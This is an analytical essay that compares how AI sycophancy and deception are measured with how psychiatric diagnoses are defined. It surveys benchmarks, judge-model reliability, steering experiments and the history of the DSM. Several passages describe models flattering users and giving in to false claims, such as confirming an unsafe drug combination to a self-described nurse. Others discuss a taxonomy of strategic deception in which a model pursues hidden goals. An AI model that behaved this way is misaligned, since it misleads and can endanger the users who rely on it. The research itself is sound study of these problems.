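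SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, disputes the model's answer, and records whether the model changes it. ELEPHANT asks for personal advice, including on disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It compares the model's replies with those of ordinary people, checking whether the model validates the user more, is less direct, accepts the user's framing, or approves of conduct that others condemn. A model could easily back down about algebra and still tell a user that he should not have missed his sister's wedding, so the two tests' rankings could differ and both be correct.

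A model's score also depends on which changes of answer a test counts as sycophantic. SycEval includes "progressive" sycophancy, in which a model gives up a wrong answer for a right one after the user objects. The experts in the survey gave this change an average of −0.14, almost exactly neutral. A model that readily accepts good corrections could therefore look more sycophantic on SycEval than most experts would think fair. Atwell and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by counting only the part of a model's shift that the evidence doesn't justify, but the researcher must then decide how far a rational person would have moved.

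The rankings may also differ because the benchmarks tested different models from the Gemini family, or ranked them against different sets of other models. A fair test would run both benchmarks on the same versions of the same models.

Laboratories that apply the same rule perfectly can still report different rates if each collects its own conversations. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% in the others. A laboratory that sampled only relationship advice would have reported nearly three times the overall rate for the same model, and high agreement between raters on Anthropic's transcripts would not have revealed that discrepancy.

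### Rival definitions of deception

Researchers who define deception disagree even about what evidence they need. Shi and colleagues, in a 2026 taxonomy that Ye and colleagues discuss, count sycophancy as a form of deception because it may leave the user with a false belief. DeceptionBench, a 2025 benchmark, scores both the model's internal reasoning and its final answer. Its sycophancy category covers misleading information that a model gives to win the user's favour.

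A 2025 paper by Chang uses a narrower test, which looks for cases where the model reaches one answer in its reasoning but gives another to please the user. Chang calls this sycophancy, although it is closer to what most people call lying than anything Shi gives as a reason for including sycophancy. Researchers can also ask the model the same question without pressing it and compare the two answers.

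Suppose a user asks whether she can safely take two drugs together, and the model correctly says no. She replies that she is a nurse and is sure the combination is safe. The model concludes in its written reasoning that a nurse probably knows better, and tells her she is right.

| Test for deception | Result in this case |
|---|---|
| The answer may leave the user with a false belief | deceptive |
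| The model's reasoning reaches a different answer from the one it gives | not deceptive |
| The model gives a different answer when nobody presses it | deceptive |

Raters could agree on everything the transcript says and still disagree about the label. Each test has its own faults. The first covers honest mistakes, such as a wrong date learned from training data. It also requires evidence about users' beliefs, which most studies of sycophancy do not collect. The second works only if the model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. The third would count a model as deceptive when a bad argument had simply persuaded it.

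DSM-III dealt with disputes about causes by leaving causes out of most definitions. Ye and colleagues likewise treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models write, because researchers usually cannot observe intent. This works less well for deception, because researchers who leave out what the model knew or was trying to do cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake. For example, someone who tells a friend the wrong train time has deceived him only if she knew the right one.

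### How well judge models agree with people

Researchers often use a judge model, a language model that rates another model's outputs against written instructions, because having people read thousands of transcripts would be too slow and expensive. Many do not report how reliable the ratings are. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular faults, so the share in the whole field could be quite different.

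Correcting for chance can greatly reduce measured agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on three sets of examples. In one set, MT-Bench, the judge chooses the better of two answers, and the researchers compare its choices with those of human experts. Raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

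The kappas are useful, but chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap between them and raw agreement. If people prefer the first answer about as often as the second, two raters will agree by chance half the time, and 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues excluded comparisons that people had called a tie from raw agreement but seem to have included them in kappa. That would lower kappa further, because a judge that picks a winner in a tied comparison counts as wrong.

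The judges also did much better on some material than on other material. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa ranged from 0.27 for the worst judge to 0.88 for the best. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Researchers who pick a judge because it did well on a different task may therefore choose one that does poorly on their own.

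Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement on a harder subject. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on 30 specific items, and four judge models used the same items. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for more than two raters.

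| Who agrees with whom | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| Judge models with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Judge models with each other | 0.78 |
| One judge model with itself over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

A majority of three clinicians is more stable than any one clinician, so the second row does not show that the judges did better than clinicians. When the researchers added one judge, GPT-4o, to the clinicians as an extra rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. On this task, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But the judges missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that the clinicians' majority had marked as having high potential for harm, the cases that matter most in a safety test.

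### Judges that agree with themselves

High figures like those in the last row are common and easy to misread, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts every time (above 0.95) but favoured answers in a particular position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often, but Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time.

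Repeating a judgement is also a weak test when the judge's settings leave little room for a different answer. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. They cite earlier studies in which a judge gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at that setting but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Like a psychiatrist rereading her own notes, a judge repeating its verdict at temperature 0 provides little evidence that a second rater would agree.

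Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, tested how judge models rate depression. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to make 880 "raters". Each rated the same 189 interviews for the eight symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire, which the interviewees had also filled in.

The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in total symptom scores, while stable differences between the people explained 10.5%. More than half of the raters ranked people fairly well, with an AUC of at least 0.70, meaning that a person who screened positive on the questionnaire got a higher score than one who did not at least 70% of the time. Yet two raters drawn at random from this group disagreed on whether to flag a person in 40% of cases.

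Raters disagreed mostly about how many people to flag, because some gave everyone higher scores. Lin reduced this disagreement by using questionnaire results from 40 people to adjust each rater's threshold. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but the adjusted raters still disagreed about 20% of people, down from 40%. Researchers who want comparable rates of sycophancy could similarly have every judge first rate a shared set of transcripts that people have labelled, then adjust each judge's threshold to match the labels.

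Researchers often check a questionnaire by testing whether scores on its items rise and fall together. Lin's raters scored high on this measure, with a median of 0.91, but across raters it had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). A model can score well on it and still be inaccurate if it forms one wrong impression of a person and applies it to all eight symptoms.

Averaging many raters also improved reliability less than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. A single rater had a reliability of 0.11, and averaging 165 raters, each a different combination of model, wording and format, raised it to only 0.53. If their errors had been independent, 165 raters would have reached about 0.95, and 11 would have reached 0.58. There were only 11 models, so the most likely reason is that raters built on the same model made many of the same mistakes. A hundred ratings from one model therefore improve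 reliability much less than a hundred independent ratings would.

Some of the models in Lin's study were quite small. The larger ones ranked people better but did not set their thresholds any more accurately. The best current systems might rank people better still.

### Do detailed criteria raise agreement?

Three psychiatrists had the lowest agreement of any human raters in these studies. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked them to rate 360 language-model replies to invented messages about mental health. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for whether the reply made the limits of AI clear, to 0.295, for active listening. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on psychosis, suicide and self-harm.

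The three psychiatrists did have written criteria, with detailed descriptions of the points on each of the eight 1-to-5 scales, and they had practised together beforehand. Their results still look very different from those of Bentley and colleagues.

| | Bentley and colleagues | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | six clinicians at one company, three per conversation | three psychiatrists chosen for their different approaches |
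| Material | 90 whole conversations | 360 single replies |
| Form | 30 specific items | eight broad scales |
| Preparation | training, then feedback after every 30 conversations | one 90-minute session |
| Overall alpha | 0.77 | 0.15 |

Raters may agree more on specific items than on broad scales. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the same suicide-risk test that Bentley's group studied, credits narrower questions and a fixed order of steps with helping to raise agreement. But the studies in the table differ in other ways that could also explain the results. For example, the clinicians in Bentley's study worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may share habits that outsiders don't. None of these studies gave some raters loose instructions and others detailed ones for the same transcripts. The developers of DSM-III didn't run that experiment either, and it would be much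 cheaper with saved conversations than with patients.

Agreement also depends on which quality is being rated, even when the form and the raters stay the same. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies meant to give emotional support. Kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe" but 0.40 for "Endorse", which sounds closer to sycophancy. With only 60 replies, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that judge models' absolute ratings were also much less reliable for safety (an ICC as low as 0.12) than for what the paper calls cognitive attributes (0.48 to 0.92). A single figure for a judge's reliability can therefore hide poor agreement on the quality a researcher cares about.

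Some of the figures in Jafari and colleagues' study may be low because the replies varied too little. One psychiatrist's average ratings on the two scales for harm were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5. When nearly every reply gets the same score, the real differences between replies are small, so a few disagreements between raters can bring the ICC close to zero. Kappa falls for the same reason when a disorder is rare.

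This cannot explain the disagreement on the scale for the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague scored 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

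Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such differences, because they come from different views of good care. They are right that the two psychiatrists hold different views, but too pessimistic about measurement. Both psychiatrists could easily answer "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?", and they would almost always agree. They could answer separately whether the reply recommends professional help. A form with these two items would record what each reply contains and leave open how much each item should count towards a good score. With a single scale for "boundaries", each psychiatrist has to decide those weights privately, and the average of their scores may match a standard that none of them holds.

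## Whether one label picks out one condition

Even when clinicians agree on every patient's diagnosis, they may be giving one name to several different problems. If so, researchers looking for a cause or a treatment will average over patients whose problems have different causes or respond to different treatments. Researchers trying to explain or reduce sycophancy in models run the same risk.

### Counting the ways to be depressed

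The nine symptoms of depression in DSM-5 are low mood and slightly updated versions of the eight on the Feighner checklist. A diagnosis requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest.

The number of ways to have five or more of nine symptoms is

C(9,5) + C(9,6) + C(9,7) + C(9,8) + C(9,9) = 126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

where C(9,5) is the number of ways to pick five things out of nine. Some of these sets contain neither core symptom, so all their members come from the other seven:

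C(7,5) + C(7,6) + C(7,7) = 21 + 7 + 1 = 29

That leaves 227 combinations that qualify.

The list for depression has only nine symptoms, so two patients with five each must share at least one, but they need not share more. Suppose one woman has low mood, has lost weight, sleeps badly, moves slowly and is always tired. Another has lost interest in everything, feels worthless, cannot concentrate, thinks about suicide and is always tired. Both have depression, but fatigue is the only symptom they share.

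Some pairs of patients share even less. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* points out that three of the nine symptoms cover opposites: eating or weighing more or less, sleeping too much or too little, and being agitated or slowed down. If the one shared symptom is a change in sleep, one patient may lie awake all night while the other sleeps for twelve hours. Counting the opposites separately raises the number of combinations from 227 to 945, close to the paper's figure of roughly 1,000.

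### How much patients' symptoms vary

*Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* cites work by the psychiatrist Mark Zimmerman, who found 170 of the 227 qualifying symptom combinations among 1,566 outpatients. Dividing depression into subtypes may not reduce this variety. The paper also cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that there are more ways to qualify for melancholia, a traditional subtype, than for depression itself, because the subtype adds its own checklist.

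The best-known count of real cases comes from STAR*D, an American antidepressant trial with 4,041 patients. In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, Fried and Nesse (2014) tested the assumption that everyone with the diagnosis has a similar condition. They listed the combination of symptoms that each of 3,703 of the patients reported at the start of treatment. They found 1,030 different combinations, and 501 of these, nearly half, occurred in just one patient each, so these patients made up only 13.5% of those counted.

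They concluded that depression may not be a single consistent syndrome. Their count of symptom profiles is weak evidence for this, because one disease could produce as many. If a disease caused each of twelve symptoms in 70% of patients, independently of the others, 3,703 patients would be expected to show about 1,500 different profiles. Some of the profiles they counted may also belong to people whose own answers would not have met the criteria for depression. In *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology*, a later analysis of the same trial, only 2,498 of 3,717 patients met the criteria on a questionnaire, although the trial had required a checklist diagnosis of depression.

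Spiller and colleagues (2024) examined how often each combination of symptoms occurs, using questionnaires and symptom ratings from four large American datasets. The National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* summarises their results.

| Diagnosis | People | Share with one of the ten commonest combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probable schizophrenia | 3,959 | 91.3% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 63,742 | 84.9% |
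| PTSD | 41,543 | 70.4% |
| Depression | 46,259 | 55.4% |

National Elf Service finds these figures reassuring because researchers can start with a few typical profiles. This is reasonable advice, but depression is the least reassuring case in the table, since 45% of people fall outside the ten most common combinations. Spiller and colleagues also simulated an invented disorder with five symptoms and again found a few common combinations and many rare ones. Researchers can infer little about causes from this pattern, because it seems to arise whenever some symptoms are more common than others and tend to occur together, whether or not they have a single cause.

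A better test is whether the symptoms behave like interchangeable signs of one disease. Fried (2015), in *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, argues that they do not, and that adding them into a total score hides this. If they were interchangeable, it would hardly matter which ones a questionnaire included. But the common rating scales overlap little and list 52 symptoms between them, according to Neuroscience News' *The Heterogeneous Nature of Depression*, so two drug trials that use different scales may enrol different kinds of people. *DSM-5 Criteria and Depression Severity* also cites a study in which two dimensions fitted the DSM symptoms better than one. Two dimensions can still be closely related, so this does not establish that depression is two illnesses.

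### Overlapping diagnoses and missing boundaries

A diagnosis may cover several conditions, and a person with only one condition may also receive several diagnoses. *Prevalence, Severity, and Comorbidity of 12-Month DSM-IV Disorders* (Kessler, Chiu and colleagues, 2005) reported on a survey of 9,282 American adults. Among those with a disorder in the past year, 45% had at least two and 23% had three or more.

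Some of this overlap comes from the lists themselves. Fatigue, poor concentration and bad sleep count towards both depression and generalized anxiety disorder, so a patient with these three symptoms already meets part of the criteria for each. The rest could mean that the two disorders share a cause, that one leads to the other, or that psychiatrists have split a single condition in two.

Taxometric methods test whether there is a line to draw. They rely on covariance, a measure of how far two scores rise and fall together. Suppose that two symptoms are unrelated among ill people and also unrelated among well people, but that ill people score higher on both. In a mixed group, the covariance of the two symptoms is

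P × (1 − P) × d₁ × d₂

where P is the share of the group who are ill, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between ill and well people's average scores on each symptom. This is zero if everyone is ill or everyone is well, and largest when half are ill. A researcher can therefore sort people by a third symptom and measure the covariance of the first two at each level. If the illness is a distinct category, the covariance should peak where ill and well people mix. If it is a matter of degree, the covariance should stay roughly level.

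*Dimensions over Categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 taxometric findings from 183 articles. Findings that favoured a difference of degree outnumbered those that favoured a distinct category by five to one. Mental disorders were no more likely to look like categories than normal differences between people, such as personality traits. A few conditions, including autism and alcohol use disorder, could still plausibly be categories.

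This is good evidence against sharp boundaries, and it fits Kendell and Jablensky's failure to find zones of rarity. It does not show that the diagnoses are mixtures of several conditions, because a single property that one number can describe, such as height, can also vary by degree.

### Symptoms that cause one another

Much of this debate rests on the assumption that if depression is one condition, its symptoms must have a common cause, as a lung infection causes both fever and a cough. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has instead proposed a network theory, in which symptoms cause one another. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which Borsboom co-wrote, gives an example. Criticism makes a person feel guilty, guilt lowers her mood, low mood makes her feel hopeless, and hopelessness deepens the guilt. The symptoms can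 then keep each other going after the criticism has stopped.

On this account, symptoms can cluster without a common cause, and they can vary between patients because people enter the loop at different points. A survey taken on a single day can't be used to tell the two accounts apart, because both predict that the symptoms will occur together. Their predictions differ when a doctor treats one symptom. If an infection causes both a cough and a fever, cough medicine won't lower the fever. But if poor sleep causes fatigue and fatigue lowers mood, a patient who starts sleeping well should also become less depressed.

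Lee and colleagues looked for such loops in twelve language models. They first found patterns in each model's internal activity that corresponded to text about symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt or grandiosity. Each model then answered the same 30 questions over 50 rounds. For each question, the researchers showed it only its previous answers to the other 29. They artificially strengthened one symptom for the first 25 rounds. In Qwen3-32B, the model they describe most fully, symptoms from the same diagnosis rose as well, and many stayed high after the strengthening ended.

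The experiment shows that such a loop can sustain itself, but the design supplied part of it, because each round's answers became the next round's input and the questions were directly about the symptoms. The models had also learned from human writing, in which guilt and hopelessness often appear together. Lee and colleagues consider such explanations and argue that each either complements their own or fits the data less well.

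Sycophancy could work in a similar way within a long conversation. A model that has given in on one point might flatter the user in its next reply because the concession is now part of the text it is continuing. A researcher could test this by replacing the concession with a firm answer and seeing whether the flattery disappears.

### Steering agreement and praise separately

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) changed a model's internal state to test whether two kinds of sycophancy depend on each other. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, and in sycophantic praise, it flatters the user. For example, if a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a reply that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5 contains both kinds. They also studied genuine agreement, in which the model agrees with a user who is right. In the main experiments, they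 used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy.

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over replies that showed a behaviour and over replies that did not, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a "direction" for that behaviour. Adding a multiple of it to the model's internal numbers as the model writes, called steering, should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting it should make the behaviour rarer. The table shows the effects in percentage points, averaged over the model's layers.

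| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering one behaviour changed that behaviour much more than the others. Sycophantic and genuine agreement were also separable, which is more surprising because the two can look identical in the text. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B their directions almost coincided, but by layer 25 they were nearly at right angles. A developer may therefore be able to target sycophantic agreement specifically, rather than suppress all agreement and risk making the model contradict users who are right.

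The results were less clear on a harder test with longer conversations. Steering Qwen3 30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns earlier when it was steered towards genuine agreement. But the two kinds of steering had similar effects on how many times the model changed its position, raising the number by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a family of behaviours rather than a single construct. Their experiments show that a model need not use one internal mechanism for both agreement and praise. They also count against a network account of these two behaviours, at least within a single reply, since more agreement did not bring more praise. But they leave open whether the behaviours share an earlier cause, such as training on the ratings of users who like both. A doctor can bring down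 a fever without affecting the cough, even when one infection causes both. The researchers also varied praise and correctness independently when they built their examples, so their data could not show whether flattery and false agreement naturally tend to occur together.

Two kinds of sycophancy may also be separate in some models but not in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each test conversation, the user objected after the model had corrected them or taken a neutral position. The researchers trained a simple detector to recognise one kind of sycophancy from the model's internal state, then tested it on the other kind, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

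| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on facts, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A detector for one kind of sycophancy worked nearly as well on the other kind in Gemma, but did much worse in Llama. The steering directions for the two kinds were also close together in Gemma and almost unrelated in Llama. Two fairly small models are weak evidence of how common each pattern is, and Llama's detectors may have picked up incidental differences between the two sets of conversations, as Baez and colleagues acknowledge. But if the difference between the models is real, "sycophancy" could be one condition in one model and two in another, and no single checklist would match the internal structure of both.

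### What people perceive as sycophancy

Psychologists usually ask whether a trait is one thing by giving people many questions and checking which answers go together, a method called factor analysis. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, did this for sycophancy. Across three studies, 877 people each read one conversation with a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers began with 30 statements and ended with eight, which formed three groups:

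- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning assumptions
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation

Three factors fitted the ratings significantly better than one, and the factors were related to trust in the chatbot in different ways. Participants who rated the chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the second and third studies), while those who rated it as more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). The total score was almost unrelated to trust because these two effects largely cancelled out.

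Even so, Rehani and colleagues argue that the three factors share an underlying construct, which would justify using a total score. They estimate that a general factor accounted for 70% of the variance in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third.

The design of the experiment probably inflated these figures. The researchers told some chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and others to challenge the user, so agreement and flattery rose together. In the second study, the sycophantic chatbots scored 1.76 points higher on agreement and 1.65 points higher on obsequiousness, and about half the participants read each kind. By the covariance formula from taxometrics, the instructions alone contributed 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.76 × 1.65 = 0.73 to a total covariance of about 0.89. Among people who read the same kind of chatbot, the correlation between agreement and obsequiousness is only about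 0.22, compared with 0.61 in the whole sample. For the third study, the same calculation gives 0.27 instead of 0.49.

Judge models may make sycophancy look even more unified than it is. When three of them rated all 838 conversations, they gave the sycophantic chatbots between 1.9 and 2.2 points more for excitement. In the second study, human ratings differed by only 0.4 points. Perhaps the judge models rated every item according to one overall assessment of each chatbot, as Lin's raters seem to have done with depression. A factor analysis of such ratings could produce a single factor that came from the judge.

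None of this shows whether models that give in too easily also tend to flatter. To find out, researchers would have to give several tests to many models and correlate the scores. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.05 and 0.72, and models from the same company are not independent cases. Ye and colleagues offer two hints that the scores may not correlate. Gemini has opposite positions on two benchmarks, and GPT-5 still scored as substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's requests for personal advice, although OpenAI said in 2025 that it had made the model less sycophantic.

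The behaviours also seem to affect users differently. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and others that separated validating language from one-sided facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A developer who worries about polarisation therefore has reason to measure the use of one-sided facts separately.

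### Sycophancy as a kind of deception

Definitions of model behaviour can overlap, as depression and anxiety do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception as producing outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs, so they count much sycophancy as deception.

One scheme classifies deception by three features. The first is what the output misrepresents, such as facts, the model's confidence or its sources. The second is the method, which can be a false statement, an omission, or a true statement that misleads. The third is whether the model misleads as a side effect of training ("behavioral" deception) or to achieve a goal ("strategic" deception). The scheme lists seven things a model can misrepresent, but two of them, promises and the model's own aims, apply only to strategic deception. That makes (5 × 3 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 36 types,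 and any one of them is enough for the label. Two models that both count as deceptive may therefore have nothing in common except that they mislead people.

Shi and colleagues describe a model that wrongly tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The same words could have three causes. The model may have filled a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. It may have better information but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. Shi and colleagues think most current sycophancy is of the second kind, but that a model which understood how people rate it could learn to agree strategically.

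The broad definition has two advantages. Researchers can apply it without deciding whether a model has beliefs or intentions, and it helps them see what benchmarks rarely test. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all tested false statements, nine tested omissions, and only three touched on true statements that mislead. Someone who studied only invented facts or only sycophancy might not have noticed this gap.

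However, their own account shows that the label is a poor guide to fixing the model. They expect better training signals to reduce behavioral deception, but think strategic deception requires limits on what the model pursues and ways to detect hidden goals. To tell the two apart, they recommend changing the model's incentives and seeing whether it still misleads, or looking for signs in its reasoning and internal activity. A developer has to make this distinction before choosing a remedy, whether or not she calls the original answer deceptive.

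The overlap can also make one problem look like two. Suppose a model accepts users' false claims in 30 of 100 conversations and misleads nobody in the other 70. A laboratory using the broad definition would report a rate of 30% for sycophancy and 30% for deception. If it tested many such models, the two scores would be strongly correlated, and someone might conclude that sycophancy leads to deception. The correlation would come entirely from counting the same answers twice. But neither category contains the other. A model that adopts a user's taste in music may be sycophantic without causing any false belief, and one that invents a citation may be deceptive without flattering anyone.

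Researchers can avoid some of this mixture by requiring every item on a list. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gave some cue, the model shifted towards it, and the reply became worse as a result. Every case then shares three features, whereas two patients diagnosed with depression may share only one symptom. But the definition probably excludes a model that praises every essay whatever the user says, since there may be no cue for it to follow. Cases that meet all three conditions may also have different causes. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) suggests, as a prediction rather than a result, that different combinations of personality-like traits could produce different kinds of sycophancy, such as emotional agreement in one model and strategic flattery in another. Both kinds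 could meet the definition.

### When a mixed category is good enough

A defender can accept all this and reply that a label may be useful for screening even if it covers several conditions. Fever has hundreds of causes, but nurses still take temperatures because a high reading is a sign that a patient needs attention. Further tests then show what is wrong. Kendell and Jablensky's defence of useful diagnoses likewise does not require depression to be one illness. A doctor who asks about the nine symptoms may find a patient at risk of suicide, whatever caused the patient's condition.

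This reply is sound when the next step is a closer look and a false alarm does little harm. The screen must also check each behaviour separately. Suppose an update to a model cuts the rate at which it gives in to false claims from 20% to 5%, but raises the rate of unwarranted praise from 10% to 25%. The average stays at 15%, so a developer who watches only that will see no change. If she investigates whenever either rate exceeds 15%, she will flag both the old and new versions and know which fault to look for in each. This rule works even if the two behaviours are unrelated.

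A mixed category is harder to defend when people use it to choose a treatment. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 60% in one kind of depression, which a quarter of patients have, and does nothing for the others. A trial of all depressed patients would find a rise from 30% to 37.5%. Researchers might then dismiss the drug as barely effective, or doctors might prescribe it to the three-quarters of patients it cannot help.

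A shared remedy can still work moderately well on separable behaviours. Earlier researchers had reduced "sycophancy" by steering with one direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this worked because a direction computed from mixed examples points partly towards each behaviour. If two behaviours had directions of equal strength at right angles, steering halfway between them would push each behaviour about 71% as much as steering along its own direction.

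Baez and colleagues compared using one direction in Llama for both kinds of sycophancy with using a separate direction for each. With the shared direction, the lowest rates of sycophancy they could reach without spoiling too many replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With separate directions, they reached 9% and 7%. The shared direction was almost as good for facts but left twice as much sycophancy about opinions, which they could see only because they had scored the two kinds separately.

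## What happens when institutions adopt a provisional definition

A definition becomes harder to change once institutions adopt it. A researcher who finds that a label covers two conditions can use two labels in her next study. But once insurers pay by a diagnosis and courts use it to decide cases, changing the definition also changes who gets treatment and who is punished. DSM-III's developers called their criteria provisional, but other people soon had reasons to want them unchanged.

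### Insurers, drug regulators and courts

American insurers wanted clearer diagnoses before DSM-III existed. In the 1960s, as Mayes and Horwitz describe, the health plan for federal employees covered psychiatric treatment as fully as other medical treatment. By the mid-1970s Aetna, one of the plan's two insurers, had cut its psychiatric cover to 20 outpatient visits and 40 days in hospital a year. A vice-president of Blue Cross, the other insurer, complained in 1975 that psychiatry's terms for diagnoses and treatments were less clear and uniform than those in the rest of medicine. DSM-III supplied uniform terms that clinicians could use to claim payment.

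When payment for treatment depends on a diagnosis, narrowing the diagnosis can deprive people of treatment. In 2013 DSM-5 merged Asperger's disorder and related conditions into a single autism spectrum disorder with new criteria. Many families feared that people who did not meet the new criteria would lose services. The APA added a note that anyone with a well-established earlier diagnosis should receive the new one. This protected existing patients, but it also meant two people with identical symptoms could receive different diagnoses because only one had been diagnosed before 2013.

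Drug regulators sometimes acted on categories that the manual had not yet accepted. Premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe mood disturbance before menstruation, appeared in the 1994 edition's appendix of conditions needing further study. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration approved fluoxetine, the drug in Prozac, for it. In 2003 European regulators made the manufacturer remove the disorder from Prozac's approved uses, partly because it was only a research diagnosis. The APA made it a full diagnosis in 2013. Later research may have justified that decision, but by then a company had been selling a drug for the condition for over a decade.

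American courts have used the manual to decide who may be executed. The Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability in 2002. Florida then refused to consider other evidence of disability from prisoners who scored above 70 on an IQ test, including Freddie Lee Hall, who had scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the court rejected Florida's rule, citing DSM-5 among other sources, because a score of 71 is consistent with a true score from about 66 to 76. Three years later, in *Moore v. Texas*, it ruled that a state could not rely on outdated medical standards. In these cases the courts followed the manual's revisions and accounted for measurement error, so a definition can still change after the law adopts it.

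Personality disorders are a clearer example of resistance to change. The DSM-5 working group proposed replacing much of the old list with a system that rated how severely a patient's personality was impaired and identified the traits involved. In December 2012 the APA's trustees kept the old categories and moved the proposal to a section for further study, because they wanted to preserve continuity with existing clinical practice.

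These cases show that institutional use makes some changes harder, but not that it was the main reason the criteria changed so little. Psychiatrists may also have kept the old categories because they had nothing better. The largest American funder of psychiatric research tried to find an alternative.

### The Research Domain Criteria

Around 2009 the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) began the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework for studying mental disorders without starting from the DSM. The framework is a grid in which the rows are basic functions, such as response to threat, response to reward and working memory. The columns are ways to study each function, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and patients' own reports.

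A researcher studying fear under the DSM might recruit people with panic disorder and compare them with healthy volunteers. Under RDoC she could recruit everyone who comes to an anxiety clinic, measure how strongly each person startles at a loud noise, and see whether the strongest responses are associated with a particular brain circuit or treatment outcome. Some of those people might have depression or no official diagnosis. She could therefore find a cause that several diagnoses share. Hyman had argued that the official categories tended to hide such causes.

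In April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 appeared, Thomas Insel, the director of the National Institute of Mental Health, announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories because they lacked validity. Two weeks later, he and the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association said in a joint statement that the manual was still the best information available for clinical diagnosis. The institute could change what it funded, but clinicians still needed a diagnosis to put on a patient's record.

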